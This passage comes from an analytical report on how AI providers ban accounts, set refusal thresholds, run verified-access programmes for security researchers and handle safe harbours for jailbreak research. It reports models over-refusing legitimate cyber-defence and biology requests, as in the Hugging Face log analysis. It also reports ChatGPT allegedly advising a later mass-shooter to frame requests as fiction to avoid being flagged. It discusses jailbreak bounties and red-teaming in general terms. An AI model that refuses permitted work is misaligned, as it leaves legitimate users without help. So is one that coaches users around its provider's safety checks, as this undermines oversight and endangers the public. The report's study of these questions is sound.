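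Chats are also harder to judge than posts from the text alone. A threatening post can do harm as soon as people read it, so a moderator has much of what they need on the screen. A question about breaking into a server harms nobody by itself, so the provider has to infer what the user will do with the answer, and the facts that would settle this may be in a contract or an employer's email. A hearing is therefore likely to bring out more relevant facts for a chatbot user than for someone who posted an insult, which weakens Douek's doubts about appeals here.

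People also use these services to do their jobs. After Belo lost access to Claude, its technology chief concluded that a company should never rely on a single provider. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* points out that the same could have happened with a cloud host or a login provider, and that a company running models locally has to maintain its own infrastructure. A subscription to a second service would reduce the damage but wouldn't recover the first account's files.

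Some differences favour the providers. A banned chatbot user can still speak in public, so less is at stake for free expression. A model that can help someone write malware or handle a pathogen may also enable more harm than a single post.

### Compromises and what they cost

The easiest reform is to give reasons by category, such as "payment" or "location". The ban notice could also include the date and product involved where this is safe. Attackers would learn a little, and more users would probably appeal because they would have something specific to dispute.

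Suspending an account before banning it would give the user time to answer. The provider could freeze the account for 14 days, pause billing, allow exports and ask about the flagged activity. It would have to withhold dangerous files from the export, since an attacker might be trying to recover malware. An innocent user could still lose two weeks of work. Staff might also suspend people more readily because the measure seems mild, so total interruptions could rise.

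*Independent review* could be limited to the most serious accusations and to customers who could lose their livelihoods. If outsiders had reviewed 1% of the appeals Anthropic received in early 2026, at two hours each, the work would have required about eight full-time reviewers. Finding people who understand both hacking and evidence would be harder than paying them. Reviewers would also read private conversations, some containing clients' secrets, so the user would have to consent.

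Meta's Oversight Board is a possible model. It makes binding decisions about individual posts and recommends changes to policy. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board says that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes the board as having "a lot of fanfare, but very little power". The 75% figure doesn't settle how much power the board has, because it may include recommendations that were easy to implement.

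An *outside audit* would put independent people in charge of the random sampling described earlier. It would cover users who never appealed, so auditors would read conversations without those users' specific consent. Removing names and client details would protect privacy but might also remove the context that showed a ban was wrong. If the provider chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. If the audit found that one in five bans for hacking was a mistake, the provider would still have to reopen thousands of similar cases to help the people affected, and would probably let some attackers back in.

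## How much legitimate work does stricter enforcement suppress?

Stricter enforcement stops more abuse but also more legitimate work. If, after an audit, a provider restored thousands of accounts banned for hacking, it would help innocent users but also let some attackers back in. How strict a provider should be depends on how much harm wrongful bans do compared with missed abuse.

### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

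Suppose there is a probability *p* that an account is abusive. Let *C_w* be the cost of a wrongful action, such as banning an innocent user, and *C_m* the cost of missing an abuser. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_w*, because the user may be innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC_m*. The provider should therefore act when

*pC_m* > (1 − *p*)*C_w*

or, after rearranging,

*p* > *C_w* / (*C_w* + *C_m*).

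The earlier rule for locking an account for a day is the same inequality, with one day's costs in place of the full ones.

If a wrongful ban costs $500 and a missed abuser costs $49,500, a miss is 99 times as costly and the threshold is 1%. The provider should then ban an account that has just over a 1% chance of being abusive, even though about 99 of every 100 such accounts belong to innocent people. The share of wrongful bans overall would be lower, because many banned accounts would be far above the threshold. For example, 10,000 accounts that a script registered in an hour might almost all be abusive. But our penetration tester could easily be one of the innocent users near the threshold.

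*C_m* should be the average harm from missing an abuser of a given kind, not the worst case. Otherwise, a provider could justify banning almost anyone by imagining a large enough catastrophe. If one in 1,000 such abusers would cause $10 million of damage and the rest would cause none, *C_m* is $10,000. If a wrongful ban does $500 of harm, the threshold is about 4.8%.

These effects are hard to estimate even for a single request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests having experts rate each request on five properties. The two harm ratings cover how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how bad that attack could be. The two benefit ratings cover how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth property is technical complexity, which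 affects both harm and benefit because an expert-level answer lets people do more than they could alone.

Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for whatever the scan finds contributes much more, and finding targets online and running the exploit against them is nearly the whole attack. Linder and colleagues ignore what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. In their example, three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and erase the logs when it had one introduction, but complied when the introduction changed. Judging only the content would remove that inconsistency, but it would also make a security tester's contract irrelevant. Their framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

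### Appeals and milder penalties change the threshold

A good appeals process lowers *C_w*. Suppose a permanent ban costs an innocent user $500, but appeals restore nine out of ten such users quickly enough that each loses only $25. The average wrongful ban then costs $72.50, and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.15%. Better appeals can therefore justify banning people on weaker evidence. The provider would wrongly ban more people, and although each would lose less on average, the total harm to innocent users could rise. A provider whose appeals process rejects innocent people within seconds can't justify the lower threshold, because its wrongful bans still cost close to $500 each.

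Milder measures also harm innocent users less, which usually justifies a lower threshold for using them. In the invented figures below, a request block costs an innocent user $5 and prevents most of the harm an abuser would do.

| Choice | Cost if the user is innocent | Harm prevented if the user is abusive | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request block instead of nothing | $5 | $45,000 | 0.01% |
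| Ban instead of nothing | $500 | $49,500 | 1% |
| Ban instead of request block | $495 more | $4,500 more | 9.9% |

A provider that can block requests should use the last row to decide on a ban. Blocking already prevents most of the harm, so preventing the remaining $4,500 of harm has to justify the ban, and the evidence needs to be about ten times as strong as it would if the only alternative to a ban were doing nothing. If attackers could get around blocks by rephrasing, so that blocks prevented only $5,000 of harm, the threshold for a ban would drop back to about 1.1%.

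The cost of blocking individual messages also adds up. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 50 of the tester's 5,000 messages a year. Blocking all 50 would cost the tester $250, half as much as a ban. But a ban would stop all 5,000 messages, including the 4,950 that the classifier didn't flag. Most of the evidence on suppressed work concerns refused requests, so it can't show how much work bans suppress.

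### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

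The models most often refused some of the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. These rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such a word, so most refusals must have had another trigger. A numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals much better than a list of suspicious words.

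The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised or taking part in the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues had the refused requests rewritten without these statements, the overall refusal rate for this group fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may come from asking a second time, since they retried only the refused requests. But if the effect is real, a penetration tester who truthfully mentions a client's permission may be more likely to get a refusal, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim falsely.

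In a check of 200 responses, the software used to count refusals counted half as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that may not be right for the overall rate. The software counted only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so the checked responses can't have been typical. In the sample, it must have wrongly counted about 35 of 100 responses as refusals and missed about five refusals among the other 100. If those error rates held across the full set, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out, leaving the true rate near 12%.

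The figures for particular tasks are less reliable. The software treated the phrase "potentially malicious" as a sign of refusal, but a helpful answer about malware would often contain it. Some requests were also less clearly defensive than the title suggests. One student wanted to train a team for the competition with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. That use was legitimate, but a stranger could use the same tool to break into someone else's network.

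### What OpenAI's completion test measures

OpenAI published more recent figures in August 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for vetted security defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often the company's models respond to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

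| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards that OpenAI runs around the model. Removing them barely changed the result, so the refusals in this test must come mostly from how OpenAI trained the model. A tester with Blue access would still be refused nearly everything of this kind. OpenAI recommends Blue for other work, including malware analysis and code review, which the test was not designed to measure.

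The test doesn't measure how many such requests are legitimate. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Such a tool might be wanted by a thief or by a security team checking what an intruder could steal. Suppose 1,000 people with ordinary accounts make requests like this one, and GPT-5.6 Sol completes 15. If a tenth of the people are legitimate, the model has refused about 100 legitimate requests. If nine-tenths are, it has refused nearly 900. The completion rate is 1.5% in both cases, but only the second case suggests a serious loss of legitimate work.

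A model can refuse a direct request for an attack tool and still build one in a structured exercise, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% refusal rate doesn't apply to all exploit development. With Blue access, the model did best in the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no refusal rate for their ordinary work. OpenAI quotes a customer, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He credits better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so his example doesn't show how much of the delay refusals caused.

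### The complaints of summer 2026

In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government in a letter to reverse the restrictions, arguing that they hurt defenders more than attackers. They were objecting to a government order, so their letter is not evidence that Anthropic's own enforcement was too strict. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* blames AI providers' own limits for hindering both network defenders and researchers who look for ways to attack systems.

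The best-documented complaint came a month later from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by a swarm of AI agents that left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

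In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious files "or getting your account flagged" during an attack. He didn't claim that any provider had banned Hugging Face. But a team that fears losing its account may not ask at all, and refusal statistics would not include that lost work. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

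In August, David Bianco of Talos, the threat-intelligence group at the networking company Cisco, drew a general argument from the incident in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. Most security teams can't afford to run a leading model themselves, so they depend on a few providers. When a provider's model refuses, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attacker keeps going. Bianco advises companies to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

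Bianco's argument is sound advice, but the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of harm than he suggests. He writes that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face reports no delay, and says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also had the staff and hardware to change models quickly. A hospital with two security employees might have lost much more time.

### Needless refusals in biology

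In biology, a refusal may delay a student by ten minutes, while failing to block a harmful request could in the worst case contribute to an epidemic. The rule above therefore supports blocking requests on very weak evidence. The SecureBio test described earlier can be used to estimate how much legitimate work this blocks. GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests than its predecessor did, and 3.7 points more of the benign ones.

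Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests is harmful, and the differences in refusal rates from SecureBio's test hold in ordinary use. Out of a million requests, the stricter model would stop about 17 more harmful ones and refuse about 37,000 more benign ones, which is roughly 2,200 additional benign refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. That tradeoff might be good if each needless refusal wastes ten minutes, but it would be terrible if each one led to a biologist losing their account, unless the harm prevented were enormous. SecureBio chose its prompts for the test, so refusal rates in everyday use could be quite different, and are probably lower for benign requests.

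### Where blocked users go

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 raises a problem for enforcement in general, because attackers can switch too. If a banned attacker does the same damage with another model, the ban has prevented nothing. Let *d* be the share of the harm that an abuser would still do elsewhere. The threshold becomes

*p* > *C_w* / (*C_w* + (1 − *d*)*C_m*).

With the costs used above, the threshold rises from 1% to 2% if half the harm moves elsewhere, to 9% if 90% does, and to about 50% if 99% does. A provider that ignores this displacement will ban too many people on weak evidence.

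Bianco claims, without citing evidence, that state-backed hackers whom providers had banned "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". The law firm Mishcon de Reya says more cautiously in its summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

How much an attacker loses by switching from a commercial model to an open one depends on the gap in capability between them. Lawfare judged that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but couldn't yet run completely automated campaigns on request. That judgement may be out of date, because it came before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Forlini relays an assessment that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. She also reports that the security company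 Sysdig documented a fully autonomous ransomware attack in July, but she doesn't identify the model behind it.

Innocent users can switch as well, which reduces *C_w*. If attackers and defenders found switching equally easy, both costs would shrink by the same proportion and the threshold wouldn't change. The case against strict enforcement therefore depends on attackers switching more easily than defenders. This is plausible for skilled criminals, who can download a model without anyone's approval, while a bank's security team may have a contract with one provider and strict rules about new software. It's less plausible for amateurs who can type a question into a chatbot but couldn't set up their own model, and bans probably do the most good against them.

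### Misuse that providers have interrupted

Many attackers use commercial models despite the monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in each case. According to WDBO, one user asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

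CyberScoop described another case in which an attacker started with one stolen developer token (a credential that lets software log in) and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that spent a day reviewing such an account before acting would have been too late.

Some abuse can't move to an open model. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Another company's model wouldn't have worked because the operators wanted Claude's answers. For this kind of abuse *d* is low, though a banned operator can still try to open more accounts.

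Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware and 6.5% had used it for help moving between machines inside a hacked network. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so they are probably its clearest cases. They don't show how often its hacking bans are correct, and a penetration tester might also write malware for a client.

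These reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that bans interrupt some of it, but weaker evidence of how much harm the bans prevented. Nobody outside the company can check most of the cases, and in the cloud break-in the attacker had already taken control. The reports also don't cover what the attackers did next, which one would need to know to estimate *d*.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

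On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. The case has become the best-known example of a provider being blamed for doing too little.

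OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had banned it but decided against referring it to the police because they didn't see "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

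The attacker's victims and their families dispute OpenAI's decision not to call the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI answers that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty more complaints, which accuse the executives of putting the company's image first. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

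OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the decision in April, according to CP24's *B.C. pursuing legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026). In November the company asked a court to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). That ruling did not address whether OpenAI had been negligent.

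In this case, OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack. Critics fault it for not telling the police, not noticing the second account and, according to the plaintiffs, allowing ChatGPT to engage with the attacker's violent fantasies. A lower threshold for bans would not have fixed any of these problems, so the case doesn't prove that providers should ban more readily.

#### Telling the police is a separate decision

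Providers need a separate threshold for reporting users to the police because a mistaken report does different harm from a mistaken ban. An innocent person who is banned loses money and work, but one who is reported may find armed officers at the door. Suppose one in 10,000 people banned for violent conversations is about to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would send the police to 9,999 people who were not. Many would accept this to prevent eight deaths, but the police would still need to identify the attacker, and some visits to distressed people could do harm.

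OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary writes that the company now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. O'Leary also writes that it would refer the same account today. This should catch more real threats. It will probably also lead to more reports about people who were venting or writing a violent story, because they rarely discuss a real plan either.

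#### The cost of catching repeat offenders

The second account shows that banned users can also return to the same service, which makes *d* high even without open models. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting these users, which is reasonable but could lead to more cases like that of the user in the Russian report, whom OpenAI allegedly banned for a supposed link to someone else's closed account. Showing banned users the evidence for such a link would reduce the damage.

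What happened on the second account may also make things harder for writers. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to avoid being flagged by describing situations as fictional or hypothetical. If the report is accurate, OpenAI has good reason to be less trusting of violent scenes that a user calls fiction. But thriller writers also call their violent scenes fiction, and they are telling the truth. A blocked passage would set a writer back an afternoon, while a ban could wipe out the manuscript notes for a whole book, so it takes much less suspicion to justify blocking a passage than banning the writer.

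### Who pays for each mistake

The threshold rule includes everyone's losses, but a provider may consider mainly its own. When it wrongly bans a subscriber, it might lose $20 a month while the user loses $500. If the provider expected to bear the full $49,500 cost of a missed abuser through lawsuits and lost reputation, but counted only one month's fee as the loss from a wrongful ban, its threshold would be about 0.04% instead of 1%. It would then ban people on evidence 25 times weaker than the rule requires.

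The events of 2026 probably pushed providers toward stricter enforcement. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over one attacker, while the contracts described earlier cap most claims over a wrongful ban at a few months' fees. Anthropic temporarily lost the right to distribute its best models because someone reported a way past their safeguards, but no government is known to have punished a provider for refusing to serve a penetration tester.

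Providers can also have too little incentive to enforce their rules. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the victims will probably never know which provider was involved, so the provider bears little of the harm and has less reason to look for the account. Providers' incentives may therefore make enforcement too strict against spectacular crimes and too lax against ordinary ones.

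Compensation would correct part of this. If a provider had to pay $500 for each ban that an independent reviewer found wrongful, it would have to take the user's loss into account, and the threshold in this example would return to about 1%. The payment would also attract false claims, so compensation would work only if reviewers could see the logs and distinguish testers from thieves.

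## Do verified access and safe harbours protect researchers?

Verified access and safe harbours aim to prevent wrongful bans, whereas compensation comes only after one. Under verified access, a provider relaxes safeguards for people it has already checked. Access depends on who the person is, so the provider can turn them down. A *safe harbour* is a provider's promise not to ban or sue people who do good-faith research within published rules. Nobody has to apply for it because it depends on what the person did, but researchers may learn only afterwards whether the provider agrees that they kept to the rules.

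The two remedies also suit different work. Our penetration tester wants a model's help with attacking a client's server, and the existing verified access programmes for cybersecurity are meant for that kind of work. Another researcher might want to attack the model itself, for instance by tricking it into giving dangerous answers and reporting how. OpenAI limits its programme to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, so joining it doesn't by itself allow the researcher to attack OpenAI's models. The researcher needs a safe harbour or some other permission for that.

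### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check, and turn on a stricter login setting. That setting includes a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The login rules make it harder to steal an approved account, which would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI also monitors approved users and requires them to attest that their work is lawful.

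Red is for businesses, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions for a few individuals. It gives access to models trained specifically for security work. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, to be more cautious about users' intent. An organisation with Red needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

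How much OpenAI relaxes its safeguards depends on the model. In late November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI still applied its standard safeguards to approved Blue users on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the Codex app, approved users also have to turn on the relaxed safeguards, which are off by default.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

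Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form, from April 2026, invited people "experiencing cyber blocks" to ask for an adjustment. The programme had one tier until October, when Anthropic introduced three.

| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daybreak Blue** (OpenAI) | Individuals, businesses, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware key |
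| **Daybreak Red** (OpenAI) | Businesses, with rare exceptions | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Review of the organisation and its intended use |
| **Defense Access** (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, secure login |
| **Red Team Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of testing work, staff background checks |
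| **Specialized Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in early December because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

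The new tiers don't fit our freelance penetration tester well. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic told an applicant in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, that it would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Since October, authorised penetration testing has come under Red Team Access, which individuals can't join. The tester could apply as a one-person firm if they had a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability, but would also need an Enterprise or API account and company-wide security controls. Without that credit or a recognised accreditation, a small firm needs at least two testers with professional certifications.

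An approved firm needs a second approval before using its access to do security work for customers. Anthropic treats serving customers without this second approval as a violation of the programme's terms and a reason for removal, so a tester who overlooked the requirement could lose their access for doing their ordinary job.

### Verified access in biology

In 2025, OpenAI created a smaller equivalent for biologists, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, which it described in its safety document for GPT-5. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocked help with making weapons.

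Verified access could help an institute whose staff often get needless refusals, but probably not a student with an ordinary subscription. Vetting is also harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can permit a tester to attack its own server, which limits who might suffer. Nobody can give similar permission for an experiment whose results could endanger the public, so the provider has to judge the laboratory's safety as well as its honesty.

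### Approval covers blocks, not bans

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its programme rules that approved users will keep their accounts. OpenAI promises fewer refusals, but says that some safeguards and all its usage policies still apply. Approved users must also accept a cyber abuse policy that prohibits dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". A tester with a valid contract could therefore break the rules by scanning a server the contract doesn't cover. Anthropic also applies its Usage Policy in full and may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

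The security worker whose account OpenAI closed by mistake in June 2026 said they were already in Trusted Access for Cyber.

Approval may still reduce the risk of a ban indirectly. A provider that stops blocking someone's malware analysis may also stop counting it as a sign of abuse, but neither company has said whether it does. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and Anthropic couldn't offer it to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock didn't support such review. A reviewer may notice that a flagged user is an approved malware analyst, but Anthropic hasn't said that the review must happen before a ban or that the reviewer sees the user's application.

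A flag on an approved user is less likely to indicate abuse than the same flag on an unvetted user, which is a good statistical reason to treat them differently. Suppose one in ten people who want a model to write exploits is an attacker, and vetting admits 90% of the legitimate applicants but only 5% of the attackers. About 0.6% of approved users are then attackers. If a flag is 20 times as likely to fall on an attacker as on a legitimate user, it raises the chance that an unvetted user is an attacker from 10% to about 69%, and the chance that an approved user is one from 0.6% to about 11%.

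The provider should therefore question an approved user about the same flag before banning them. Approved users still shouldn't be immune from bans, because an attacker who gets past the vetting can do more damage with relaxed safeguards. Such an attacker may also have more convincing false documents and more patience than most, so the flag might deserve more weight than the example gives it.

Users can also lose access to an account through the login rules, without being banned. A Blue user who loses every sign-in method and all their recovery keys may be locked out permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the stricter security setting. Keeping a spare key somewhere safe reduces this risk for researchers.

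### The August 2026 loss of access

Around 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says it disappeared a day after the welcome email, and another says they had used it for more than a month. Several said they got no notice at first. The users kept their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so these weren't bans.

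OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. Its help page said that OpenAI had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and added, "This was our error." OpenAI didn't say how many people were affected or what had gone wrong. The fault may have erased valid approvals, or it may have let people in without a proper check, including some who had never qualified.

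Many users say the repair failed. They report that the new identity check rejected them or wouldn't start, and that they couldn't try again after three attempts. OpenAI hasn't confirmed these reports. One person says support staff blamed the technical issue for the original loss of approval but refused to restore it because the latest check had returned a "definitive eligibility result". OpenAI has since said that reapplying doesn't guarantee renewed access, and that support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

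Someone can also lose approval for an ordinary reason and then fail to regain it. A user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* says they lost access when their paid plan lapsed, subscribed again, and then failed an identity check they had passed before.

Losing approval could increase the risk of a ban. A researcher who received no notice might keep requesting exploits that OpenAI had allowed the day before, and the ordinary classifiers would now flag those requests. No one in the thread reports a ban for this reason. OpenAI could reduce the risk by warning users before it removes their access and disregarding flags from the days around the change. If it suspected that attackers had passed the faulty check, it would have a good reason to skip the warning, but not to count honest users' flags against them.

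### The safe-harbour proposal

Software companies had offered safe harbours to people who report security holes long before chatbots became popular. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed extending the idea to research on AI models. They examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

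Some of these companies already had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security problems such as breaking into other people's accounts. The safe harbours didn't cover someone who got a model to produce hate speech in order to report the weakness. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reliable.

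Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether those suspensions were mistakes. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney also blocked his credit cards and email addresses, so he couldn't easily open a new account, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions.

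#### The legal part

Under the proposed *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Without that promise, American companies could try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, or the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. The researchers must test only permitted systems, report weaknesses promptly, avoid harming other users, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of whether they acted in good faith.

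The company would also waive any term of service that forbids the research. Once it waives its rule against jailbreaking for good-faith research, banning someone for that research is wrongful under the definition used here.

A company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but it could change that policy. Producing some images is also a crime whatever the purpose.

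#### The technical part

A written waiver doesn't stop a classifier from flagging a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a *technical safe harbour*, in which companies make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and suggested two ways to do this.

In the first, trusted universities or nonprofits review researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace to the institution. If someone misuses a key, the institution is responsible. Meta had used a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on social media data. This is a form of verified access in which someone other than the provider vets the researchers.

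In the second, researchers start work without prior approval and can appeal if the company suspends them. The company must publish its criteria, respond within a set time and explain its decision, ideally with independent reviewers. It must also restore accounts it penalised for good-faith research. A researcher could still lose access temporarily, but the reviewer would ask whether they had followed the research rules, whereas an ordinary appeal reviewer might ask only whether they had jailbroken the model.

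### What followed

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found it unclear which activities OpenAI protected.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard form for reporting the flaws researchers find, company programmes that accept all kinds of reports and include a safe harbour, and a centre that passes each report to every company affected. A trick that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT, but a researcher who reports it to Anthropic has no assurance about how OpenAI will treat their test of its model.

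Companies also invite attacks through bug bounties, which pay people who find weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that could get GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. A bounty like this gives an invited researcher clear permission for one test, but it doesn't help someone who wants to study a different weakness or publish the results.

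HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a template for an AI research safe harbour in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and make limited exceptions to their terms. A common text saves researchers from interpreting a new policy for each company, but it protects them only at those that adopt it.

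Anthropic and OpenAI still generally prohibit jailbreaking. A separate safe harbour could exempt covered work from either company's rule, so researchers should get the terms in writing before they begin. Pliny the Liberator, whom OpenAI reportedly banned and reinstated, might not qualify even under a generous safe harbour, because publishing a jailbreak immediately would break the usual confidentiality rule.

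### Impostors

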